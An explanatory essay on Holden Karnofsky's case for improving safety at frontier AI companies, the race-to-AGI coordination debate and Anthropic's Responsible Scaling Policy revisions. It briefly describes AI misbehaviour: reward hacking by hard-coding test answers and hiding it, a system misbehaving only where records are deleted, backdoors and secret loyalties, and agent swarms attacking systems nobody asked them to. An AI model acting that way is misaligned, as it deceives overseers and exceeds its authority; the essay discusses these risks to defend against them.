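# Holden Karnofsky's case for improving AI safety practices from inside and alongside frontier companies

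## Karnofsky's case for changing what AI companies do

Frontier AI companies are the few firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the world's most capable AI models. People who fear that such models could cause a catastrophe have mostly either researched alignment (getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend) or tried to persuade governments and the public to act. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, thinks many of these people would achieve more by changing what the companies do, whether as employees or from outside. He made this argument in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview that the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025 and published on 30 October 2025.

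### His background and his stake

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and then Open Philanthropy, a foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, that has directed more than $4 billion in grants. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He later wrote about voluntary commitments by AI companies while at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, according to the Berkman Klein Center's biography, *Holden Karnofsky*. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*).

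Karnofsky advises Anthropic on preparing for much more advanced AI. Much of this work concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's published plan linking what its models can do to the protections it will apply. He also leads on threat modelling, which means deciding which harms the company should guard against and what defences each one requires.

Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and co-founder. In the interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, put the family's stake at tens or conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars, which turned out to be far too low. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, the filing listed about 241 million shares under her name, including about 264,500 options and stock units that belong to Karnofsky. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, valued the holding at $14.2 billion,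 using the price investors had paid that spring. The holding is roughly 1.4% of the company, and a stake of that size would already have been worth about $850 million at Anthropic's valuation in early 2025. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also names Amodei as chair of the board and gives the seven co-founders jointly 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, although a separate trust elects most of the directors.

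Karnofsky acknowledges all of this. He told Wiblin that listeners should think about the incentives of anyone who speaks from inside an AI company, and that he has never wanted people to just trust him. He says he does not care about money, but does not expect people to believe him. His marriage also shaped his career choice. Much of what a nonprofit offers is neutrality, but because of his marriage nobody would have seen him as neutral wherever he worked, so he gave up less than most people would by joining a company. His own move to Anthropic is therefore poor evidence about what others should do, and he says he does not think everyone who cares about AI safety should work there. The interviewer also had a connection to disclose, since Open Philanthropy is the largest donor to 80,000 Hours.

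### Work with a result at the end

Karnofsky remembers AI safety in about 2016 as a frustrating field. People could theorise about systems that did not exist yet or raise awareness, but they had little chance of finding out whether their work had helped. He titled one essay in his series on the importance of AI "Call to vigilance" because he had no actions to call for.

By 2025 he thought this had changed, and he calls the new kind of job "well-scoped object-level work". It is well-scoped because the worker has a defined problem, a manager, an organisation behind the project, and a way to tell whether it succeeded. It is object-level because the work acts on the risk directly, rather than succeeding by getting other people to agree.

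One of his examples is reward hacking, where a model scores well on a task without doing it. A model asked to write a program might hard-code the answers needed to pass the tests. Researchers can tell the model during training that such shortcuts are fine, then tell it in real use that they are not. Training then no longer rewards the model for disobeying its instructions. Karnofsky says this apparently works to some extent, and researchers can check by counting how often the model cheats. A lower count could also mean that the model has learned to hide its cheating better. He thought the models of the time were flaky enough for researchers to put some bounds on that possibility, but this reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

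The interview's introduction cites 39 projects of this sort, including training deliberately deceptive models for study, stockpiling protective masks against pandemics, and giving AI systems a way to end a conversation. Karnofsky says these are only the ones he knew about. He would also like slightly fewer people to go into US federal policy. He considers it good work, but thinks it had drawn a little too much of the field's effort given how unwelcoming the political climate was.

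A good share of the 39 depend on an AI company doing something differently. He does not put these under a heading of their own, but they fall into several recognisable kinds:

- Safeguards that cost little to run. His standard example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which make it much harder to jailbreak a model, that is, to trick it into giving help it should refuse.
- Published rules for how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's model spec. The open questions include whether a model should try to bring about good outcomes or only do as it is told, and whether it should report other AI systems that misbehave. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes taking a job on the equivalent document for Anthropic's model Claude.
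- Security against sabotage, including backdoors and secret loyalties, where somebody tampers with a model so that it covertly serves a particular person or another AI system.
- Monitoring of use. Anthropic's Clio system tracks trends in how people use Claude while protecting customers' privacy, and Karnofsky wants companies to watch what AI systems do on their own premises as well.
- Transparency documents, such as frontier safety policies (the general name for plans like the RSP) and the system cards that describe a new model, which give outsiders something to hold a company to.
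- Working out what to ask companies for in the first place.

Karnofsky points out that protection against sabotage helps even if only some AI companies have it, while protection against theft helps mostly when nearly all of them do. If three of ten companies with equally capable models made theirs impossible to steal, a hostile government would steal from one of the other seven, and the world would be barely safer. But if attackers corrupted the models of seven companies, the remaining three would still give the world reliable AI, and they could win customers by proving that their models were clean. Karnofsky had long emphasised theft and was shifting his emphasis towards sabotage when he gave the interview.

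### Three routes to impact

Anthropic is competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Karnofsky thinks the race would go on much the same without Anthropic. He also thinks a company at the frontier can reduce risk in ways that others cannot, and he names three.

Karnofsky is most excited about the possibility that a company can take a risk-reducing idea, work on it until it is cheap and practical, and then get competitors to adopt it. In his account, the company tries someone's half-baked idea, finds that it breaks in a hundred ways and costs more than anyone expected, and fixes the problems one by one. A group with no product and no customers would have trouble discovering most of these problems.

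A second possibility is a race to the top. If a company gains recruits or goodwill because people see it as responsible, its competitors have a reason to become more responsible too, and they may come up with safety measures the first company never thought of.

A frontier company can also inform the public by publishing what it learns about how its models behave in testing and in customers' hands. This can help even if competitors copy nothing. Of the routes, this is the one where the need for a frontier company is least clear, because Karnofsky also praises outside research groups such as METR and Epoch for telling the public what AI can do. But those groups lack the company's view of how millions of people use its models.

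All three routes require a company to give up some time, money and competitiveness to make its AI safer, which is usually called the safety tax. Wiblin asked how any company could accept this tax and still keep up, and Karnofsky admitted that a few years earlier he had doubted it was possible. He gave two answers. The first was that many of Anthropic's best people are there because they want to take on the safety tax, so taking it on attracts the staff who make the company good enough to keep up. The second was to keep the tax low, and he compared safety measures to solar power. Nobody was going to give up coal for a clean source of energy that was much worse, but public money paid for years of early research, and eventually solar panels could compete on their own merits. A safety measure can likewise take a lot of effort to develop and then need few resources to run.

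His example of a technique that spread this way throughout the industry is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He knows the example is awkward, because some critics say the technique was never really a safety measure and spread because it made the products more useful. If they are right, its success is weak evidence that companies would also adopt measures that make a model safer without making it sell better.

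Karnofsky's talent argument would fail if most safety-minded people joined the least careful companies, hoping to do more good there. Responsible companies would then lose their recruiting advantage, and the race to the top would reverse. His rule of thumb is that eight or nine out of ten should join the most responsible company they can find, and one or two should try the others. He also accepts that competition might some day force Anthropic to spend everything on keeping up, which he called "a very strong possibility".

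Wiblin raised a more basic worry, that several companies might adopt good practices and the most reckless one might still build the AI system that does the damage. Karnofsky replied that the side with most of the resources usually wins. Most societies have a fair degree of law and order even though criminals ignore rules that bind the police. If the leading companies' systems run most of the economy and are reasonably well behaved, they can help to detect and stop the bad ones. He allowed that biological weapons may be an exception, since a small attacker might overwhelm a large defence, and he said the argument fails if the reckless companies are ahead. His reply works only if safety practices reach the companies with the strongest models, which is far from certain, so it depends heavily on the first two routes.

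### The cage-free comparison

Karnofsky's model is the campaign for farm animal welfare. When Open Philanthropy became interested in the cause, many campaigners were staging protests with fake blood or handing out leaflets to turn people vegan, and they probably hoped for an eventual legal ban on factory farming. The foundation hired Lewis Bollard, who favoured going directly to corporations, as some advocates were already doing. Advocates would ask a grocer or fast-food chain to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. If the company hesitated, ten protesters might turn up outside. Companies signed because they disliked the publicity and could afford the change, and as more signed, the rest followed faster.

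Karnofsky agrees that a law would have achieved more, but many interests fight over every line of a law, and he found companies vastly easier to influence. He calls the animal welfare campaign Open Philanthropy's most successful programme in terms of general impact on the world. He says it worked only because some measures were cheap for the companies and still did the animals some real good. The campaigners also had to accept the modest aim of improving the situation, even if it would still not be good.

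Karnofsky put adherence to cage-free pledges at "like 50%, maybe more", with further protests against companies that fell short. This was a rough figure given in conversation, and he suggested asking Bollard about it. Even if the figure is right, partial adherence may help less in AI. When half the companies keep a cage-free pledge, their hens are better off whatever the other companies do. The same is true of some AI safety measures, such as protection against sabotage, but companies that broke a pledge to protect against theft would undo most of the benefit of others keeping it.

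Karnofsky sees differences between campaigning for hens and campaigning for AI safety. AI companies are bigger than food companies and probably more willing to ignore a protest. Hen campaigners also had a clear demand, cage-free eggs, while much of the work in AI is still figuring out what the equivalent demand would be. He suspects that persuading companies may be the easy part once that demand is found, because they already compete for staff by claiming to care about safety. He expects pressure to work more through news coverage that changes how employees feel about their employer than through pickets.

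Wiblin's counterexample was xAI, whose model Grok had recently called itself Hitler and produced antisemitic remarks. Despite press coverage, the company kept operating and hiring. Karnofsky answered that xAI does take some precautions and has a frontier safety policy, and that some food companies have poor standards too. He would not like a world in which the leading companies take more care than those behind them, but thinks it could still be much safer than one where nobody had tried. This defends partial success well enough, but it does not show that public pressure works on a company whose staff and customers are not much bothered.

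Karnofsky does not intend voluntary measures to replace regulation. He says he sees no way to reach a really low level of risk unless government policy plays an important part, because the science of making AI safe is immature and only common rules can free companies from the pressure to race. In the meantime, voluntary measures can raise the minimum standard of safety and help lawmakers see what works in practice.

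### A worked example: deleted records

Many customers use AI models under zero-data-retention terms, which means the AI company deletes every exchange, nobody there reads it, and a court could not obtain it later.

If an AI system working on one of these customers' computers used an employee's login to do serious damage, investigators would find the actions recorded under the employee's name. Without a record of what the system received and did, they might be unable to tell whether the employee gave the order, an intruder broke in, or the system acted on its own. Karnofsky adds that a capable system might work out which customers have these terms and misbehave only with them.

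He argues that this should worry supporters of strict regulation most, because many of them expect a disaster, a "Chernobyl for AI", to create the political will for it, and a disaster that nobody can trace to AI would not do so. He compares this with the origin of COVID-19. He thinks a laboratory leak is unlikely, but that proof of one would probably have changed how people reacted. He adds, though, that the follow-up to the pandemic was so weak that proof might have made no difference. For AI too, good records make a strong response possible but do not guarantee one.

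Keeping the records is technically easy, but companies delete them because customers have privacy and business needs. Karnofsky considers those needs legitimate, so he is looking for a compromise and offers two starting points.

One option is to hold records for a limited period in a secure environment. The company would have to pay for storage and protection, and the secrets in those records might attract thieves and litigants. It could also lose customers who insist on deletion. In return, investigators could reconstruct any incident that came to light within the period, though they could not explain damage that surfaced later. If the rule covered everyone, an AI system also could not seek out a customer whose records weren't kept.

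The other is to let customers choose to share certain kinds of data and to reward them for it, for example with higher usage limits. This uses some of the company's computing power but drives no customers away. It would be less effective, because the customers with the most to hide would decline, as would many with good reasons for secrecy, so the gap would remain where a misbehaving system would be most likely to exploit it. The company would still learn more about how its models ordinarily behave, which has some value of its own.

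The reward scheme is easier to ask of a single company if measures are judged, as Karnofsky judges them, by how little they burden the company. Compulsory retention would help an investigation more, but a company that imposed it alone could lose customers to any competitor still willing to delete data, so it makes more sense as an industry-wide rule.

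## Whether the race to AGI is a coordination problem

Some people think working at Anthropic is wrong in itself, however much good an employee might do there, because the company is racing to build something its own leaders call dangerous. Karnofsky accepts that joining the race would be wrong if every AI company wanted to go slower and hurried only to keep up with the others. He compares that situation to littering. One wrapper makes little difference to a street, but everyone would be better off if the people who reason that way didn't litter.

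The race to AGI would be a coordination problem if all the parties preferred to hold back together but each lacked assurance that the others would. Wiblin described this as the most common picture of the race among people who are anxious about AGI, but Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he finds it "really weird".

Karnofsky says many of the people racing to build AGI do not think the risks are serious. Others may accept the risks, and he imagines someone who sees a 10% chance of destroying the world and a 10% chance of owning the most successful business of all time, and considers that a gamble well worth taking. Such people would not slow down even if everyone else did. They would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, because they would have a better chance of winning and could hire the people who want to work at the frontier.

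He then considers what he calls non-causal decision theory, in which a person asks what would happen if everyone like them acted as they do, rather than what their own act will cause. Karnofsky thinks this gives him no reason to leave the race, because his decision has little or no correlation with the decisions of people who dismiss the danger. Even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expects "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI to move more slowly, other things equal, but doesn't think a slight slowdown is worth giving up the ways of reducing risk that only a frontier company has.

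### Two companies, then five

Whether the race to AGI is a coordination problem depends heavily on the racers' beliefs, as a small example shows. Two companies each choose whether to race or slow down, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The rankings are illustrative and do not come from Karnofsky.

| Outcome for the company | If it fears the risk | If it dismisses the risk |
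|---|---|---|
| It races and the other slows | 4 | 4 |
| Both slow | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 3 |
| It slows and the other races | 1 | 1 |

A company that fears the risk faces a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gets it 4 instead of 3 if the other company slows, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Racing is better either way, which game theorists call "dominating". Two worried companies therefore end up with 2 each, when they could have had 3 if both had slowed. Both would gain if they could sign an agreement to slow and check that the other was keeping it.

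A company that dismisses the risk also does better by racing, whether its rival slows down (4 instead of 2) or races (3 instead of 1). But this company prefers an open race to a joint slowdown, which it thinks would only delay its products. An agreement to slow down would lower its payoff from 3 to 2, so it would refuse to sign, however good the verification. Since both kinds of company race, nobody can tell them apart just by watching what they do.

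Correlation between the companies' choices matters only if both are worried. If the payoffs are amounts rather than ranks, and a worried company thinks the other will match its choice with probability *q*, then slowing is worth 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) and racing is worth 2*q* + 4(1 − *q*). Slowing is therefore better only if *q* is above three quarters. Against a company that will race regardless, slowing is worth 1 and racing is worth 2.

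Suppose there are five companies, and only one dismisses the risk. If all five race, each worried company gets a payoff of 2. If the four worried companies slow down and the fifth races past them, they get 1 each and it gets 4. The four will not make an agreement without the fifth, even if they trust each other completely. This assumes that the fifth company is close enough to overtake them. If it is a year behind, the four can give up most of that lead and still be in front, so an agreement among them is worth having for most of a year.

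A law changes the result because it applies to the holdout without its consent. If racing carries a penalty of 3 points, the dismissive company gets 1 for racing alone and 2 for slowing with the rest, so it slows, and the worried companies get 3 each. Any penalty above 2 points would be enough. The dismissive company is still worse off than it was in the open race, so it has a reason to lobby against the law. The law also does not bind companies in countries that have not passed it.

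Slowing alone is the worst outcome for both kinds of company, so Karnofsky can argue, without his claim about the racers' beliefs, that Anthropic would achieve little by leaving. He needs that claim to argue that racing is unlike littering and that a negotiated slowdown isn't the obvious thing to try first.

### Objections and his replies

Wiblin suggested that the leaders of OpenAI or Google DeepMind might be more worried than they admit, and might welcome a general slowdown that kept their relative positions the same. Karnofsky said he was reasonably well placed to know what the big players say in different settings, and he didn't understand this to be their view. He said that some people hide their views, that many of them are prominent or work in policy, and that some have good reasons. Others who say privately that they wish they could slow down may not mean it. Karnofsky constantly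 tells people that if everyone thought as he does, the world would probably pause AI development and demand a strong safety case before continuing, but he has seen little effect from saying so.

Karnofsky said he would have "egg on [his] face" if everyone turned out to be secretly wishing for a slowdown. It would greatly surprise him if that were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people working on AI in China.

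Wiblin also thought the race might have been more of a coordination problem in 2019, when OpenAI and DeepMind were the main contenders and people worried about AI led both. Karnofsky agreed that if worried people had withdrawn then, it would have slowed AI development more than it would now, though still only moderately. He said that others were not far behind in noticing what AI could do, and that some people who claimed to want a slowdown didn't really want one. He also thinks the extra time would have been worth less then, because nobody was doing much with it. That last point is open to doubt, since governments could have used the years to prepare even if alignment researchers could not.

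Another objection is that safety-minded people speed up the race they join. Karnofsky accepts that they do to some extent, since some of them work on making models more capable and progress would slow without them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Karnofsky's brother-in-law, similarly writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, removing any one of them would directly slow the field by a few months at most, which fits Karnofsky's word "slight". But a strong competitor also pushes the others to hurry, and Karnofsky gives no estimate of that effect. He thinks most of the slowdown from Anthropic's exit would come from the lost staff.

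Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why the people who warn of danger do not simply agree among themselves to pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk, and all are building it. She suggests that if they agreed to a mutual pause, they could bring the other necessary people along and work out how to police it. One of those people is China's leader, and she asks whether the obstacle is that nobody can contact him or that reason and incentives would not move him. Her short post offers no plan, but it puts the burden of proof on those who call agreement impossible.

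Karnofsky's argument differs from Grace's over who else is in the race. In the five-company example, she focuses on the four worried companies, while he focuses on the fifth.

Critics of Anthropic add that political will depends partly on what AI companies say, and that a company helps make a pause impossible by repeatedly telling the public that it is. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Karnofsky argued in February 2026 that if Anthropic paused alone to raise the alarm, it would look deluded in the current climate, energise its competitors and probably help them raise money and recruit. He also thinks that the leader in a race is the most credible party to offer a draw, which gives Anthropic a reason to stay in front but also to make the offer while it leads.

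Just after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks low, Karnofsky addressed whether this signalled that the company would be the first to defect. He said Anthropic had only stopped binding itself in advance and had not announced that it would go ahead whatever the risk. He would not want it to press on with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looked like a real alternative. But he strongly believed the prisoner's dilemma did not describe the situation, because some companies not far behind the frontier would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity. He declined to name them and said the situation could change.

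*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and a co-author, disputes the payoffs themselves. It argues that racing is not in anyone's self-interest, with a particular focus on powerful nations. It says supporters of racing underestimate the danger and overestimate what the winner would gain, since it is doubtful that winning would let one side dominate the other completely. Even if this is right, Karnofsky's description holds as long as the racers believe otherwise. But a company that has misjudged its interests might change its mind when it sees new evidence, whereas one that knowingly accepts the gamble would not.

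### What the racers said in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The request is for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. *Pacing the Frontier* describes a coordination problem in which each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

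Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies then agree on limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to hosting the evaluators, which would make a slowdown verifiable but would not slow development.

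Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three competitors endorsed the essay the same day. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, although he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls. Altman agreed that frontier development needed to be paced, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. The three and the essay's author were the four men Grace had named in April. One of the four was also on Karnofsky's list of people whose wish to slow down would surprise him.

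It is hard to know how much of this was sincere. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allowed that the calls might be sincere but thought a slower pace would also suit the leading labs strategically. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has something to gain from preserving the current ranking, but Karnofsky says it is also the company that can most credibly offer a draw.

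David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their favor. The dare is a poor test of sincerity because even a company that wanted a joint slowdown would refuse to go first, since slowing down alone is its worst outcome in a prisoner's dilemma.

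Zuckerberg rejected the idea within days. He said each company was responsible for making its technology safe (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026) and argued that companies already have strong commercial and legal reasons to do so (Business Times, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months*, 2026). Meta AI's chief scientist had signed the July letter, so even a senior employee's wish for a slowdown is weak evidence of what the company will do.

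By mid-October, Meta's Muse models had reached the frontier. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, concluded that this ended any hope of pacing, because coordination fails if one party does not comply. That is too strong as a general rule, since the others can ignore a holdout that is far enough behind, but they could no longer ignore Meta.

The one agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all signed was a one-page White House accord on 29 September, which called for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. A company that dismisses the risk loses little by signing such an accord, so Meta's signature does not show that it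 would accept a limit on speed.

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a firmer proposal for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, control the pace of frontier development, and limit how quickly AI could be used to improve AI. Lotz reported that Amodei wanted any federal law to set minimum requirements and let states go further in most areas.

His September essay, which three competitors endorsed, had also asked for common limits, as one would expect from companies that want to slow down but not alone. Among the leading American companies other than Meta, then, the race looks more like a coordination problem than Karnofsky allowed in July 2025. It may have become one since then, as he said it could, because Amodei's reasons for slowing down were developments of 2026.

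### Who slowed down

Anthropic did slow down a little. It delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Karnofsky's view implies that competitors will treat the delay as an opportunity, but Amodei disclosed it only on 30 November, too recently to tell whether they will.

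Altman put off selling OpenAI shares to the public, citing safety work, but this sacrificed money without slowing the company's AI development. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI launched a range of products that let AI act more independently. Musk and Hassabis announced no delay with their endorsements. Zuckerberg said that Meta had held Muse back for months, while Anthropic's delay was six weeks. If he is right, Meta waited longer even though it refused to coordinate and Anthropic called for coordination, so public positions are a poor guide to which companies are slowing down.

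China is the largest gap in any agreement. Berkowitz saw no comparable change of heart there. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. That lead may be small, since Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* puts Chinese labs well behind in computing power but "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models.

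Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Karnofsky expects China's developers to be among those who do not want to slow down. He may be right, but they would be racing now whether or not he is, so offering them a joint slowdown would test their willingness better than observing their current behavior.

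## What voluntary safety policies have achieved

Karnofsky has worked most on frontier safety policies, a tool that a company can use alone. He does not count on competing AI companies agreeing to slow down. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The RSP used if-then commitments ("if our model can do X, we will have protection Y in place") and grouped the protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models.

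Under one if-then commitment, Anthropic would turn on a set of protections called ASL-3 if a model could significantly help someone with roughly an undergraduate science education make and use a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic tested its models' knowledge of biology, and by May 2025 it felt it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, so it turned on the protections that month. Classifiers, which are separate machine-learning models, check what users ask Claude and what Claude answers, and block material that could help with a weapon. Vetted users can get exemptions, and outsiders earn rewards for finding jailbreaks. Security controls make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

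The tests had left it unclear whether the models were dangerous, a situation Anthropic (2026) called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous either. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are released before they end. The commitment worked inside the company, since Anthropic added the protections while still in doubt. But the same doubt left it with a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act.

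### What the policies were for

Karnofsky developed and pitched the idea in 2023 with the research group METR. He described their goals in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post he published on the day Anthropic rewrote its policy. They wanted to pressure companies into building protections, because falling short of an announced standard would embarrass them. They also wanted to test practices that regulation might later require, since lawmakers find it easier to require what companies already do. And they hoped that tying tests to specific dangers would create common knowledge of the risks.

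Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was not a core goal. He thought a few companies far ahead of the rest might conceivably slow down for a while, but the plan did not depend on it. METR's original description allowed a company to keep scaling if its competitors were rushing ahead, but the company was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

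Williams and Freund explain in a footnote to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their assessment for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic's version of the clause changed over time. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

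### What worked at Anthropic and what did not

Karnofsky's best evidence is Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks, which he believes would not have reached the same level without something very much like the RSP. Researchers prioritized inventing the classifiers largely because of that policy. Engineers then had to build them into the products and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the partners that sell Claude on other platforms to run the same checks. Most of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. The written policy gave them a shared goal and made one officer responsible for it.

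He is unsure whether this goal deserved so much effort. The protection also had a large gap. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded a verdict it had given in February (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A policy that makes a company publish its failures has some value, but this one did not catch the failure for most of a year.

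Karnofsky calls the effect on security mixed. The RSP led Anthropic to build up its security staff and tools, which he thinks was good. It also focused much of the company's attention on protecting the weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave its systems, and he is less sure that this was the best use of the effort. People disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. The month it activated the standard, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that a jailbreak would give many more people access to an unguarded model than a theft by an employee would. That may well be right, but it is uncomfortable to see a company narrow a requirement just as it falls due.

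The next level, ASL-4, was harder to meet. Most people took it to mean protecting the weights from state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. He did not think Anthropic should do either alone. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, which gave it a reason to keep concluding that the model had not.

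Under Anthropic's old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of a junior Anthropic researcher, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but admitted that this was getting hard to rule out and that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, then abolished the threshold two weeks later.

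Karnofsky concluded that a target puts useful pressure on a company when it is ambitious but achievable and the company can be confident that meeting it will do good. Jailbreak protection met these conditions. Security against the world's best-funded spies did not, because no company could achieve it without stopping development, so the target distorted people's judgment instead of motivating them.

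Under this rule, Anthropic could meet every target while the danger grew, because what a company can achieve may not be enough to make its models safe. Karnofsky's answer was to write down two standards, one for what the company will do and one for what safety would require.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, sets out two standards. Anthropic promises to follow its own plan whatever its competitors do. It also recommends stricter measures to the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

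| If AI can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new and worse ones | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments | The same for well-resourced attackers, probably with security that could stop many state-backed thieves |
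| Sabotage the work it is trusted with | Report on capabilities, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that it will not make a later catastrophe more likely |
| Dramatically speed up research, including AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, test alignment, publish externally reviewed reports | A strong argument that covers top-tier states, malicious insiders and the AI itself |

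If a government asked Karnofsky what rules would keep the risk low, he would recommend the rules in the right-hand column. He compares this approach to drug approval, where the developer must make the case for safety and someone else judges it.

The biggest change is that Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptable. It replaced that promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is a public list of goals that the company grades itself on, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports must cover models used only inside Anthropic if those models pose significant extra risk. If Anthropic wants to proceed with a dangerous model mainly because competitors' models are dangerous too, its board and the trust that elects most of the directors must both approve. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the research threshold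 and the public version leaves out something important.

An appendix still contains a conditional pause. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model past that threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or loses the lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it cannot. If a single competitor finds a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but will not necessarily delay.

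By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the text four more times. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too. The trust can now demand an outside review and must approve the reviewer. Anthropic had previously promised to show the completely unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, but the requirement is now a minimum of 200 employees.

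### The dispute over the dropped pause

Karnofsky also posted his account on LessWrong, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company even if it later wanted to change course. When he asked whether the company had broken an earlier promise not to push AI capabilities forward, they denied that it had made one and told him that the RSP was the explicit commitment he should hold them to. He exempted Karnofsky from this criticism because Karnofsky's statements to him had been consistent. Habryka does not count a policy as a commitment if the company can change it whenever it likes.

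Critics quoted an old defence of the policy by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. He answered that he had said only that the text made clear when Anthropic would pause, which it did, and that whether Anthropic might later change the text was a separate matter. Karnofsky disputed that the company could revise the policy at any time, because he had begun pushing for this revision in February 2025 and it took a year. He does wish the original policy had seemed less like a unilateral commitment.

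Aysja Johnson argued that people expected Anthropic to adjust the protections in a "living document" as it learned more, but not to drop the if-then structure, which for many of them was the whole point. Some, she said, had chosen careers because of it. Karnofsky guessed there was some truth in this but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He had always expected an untried kind of policy to change beyond recognition.

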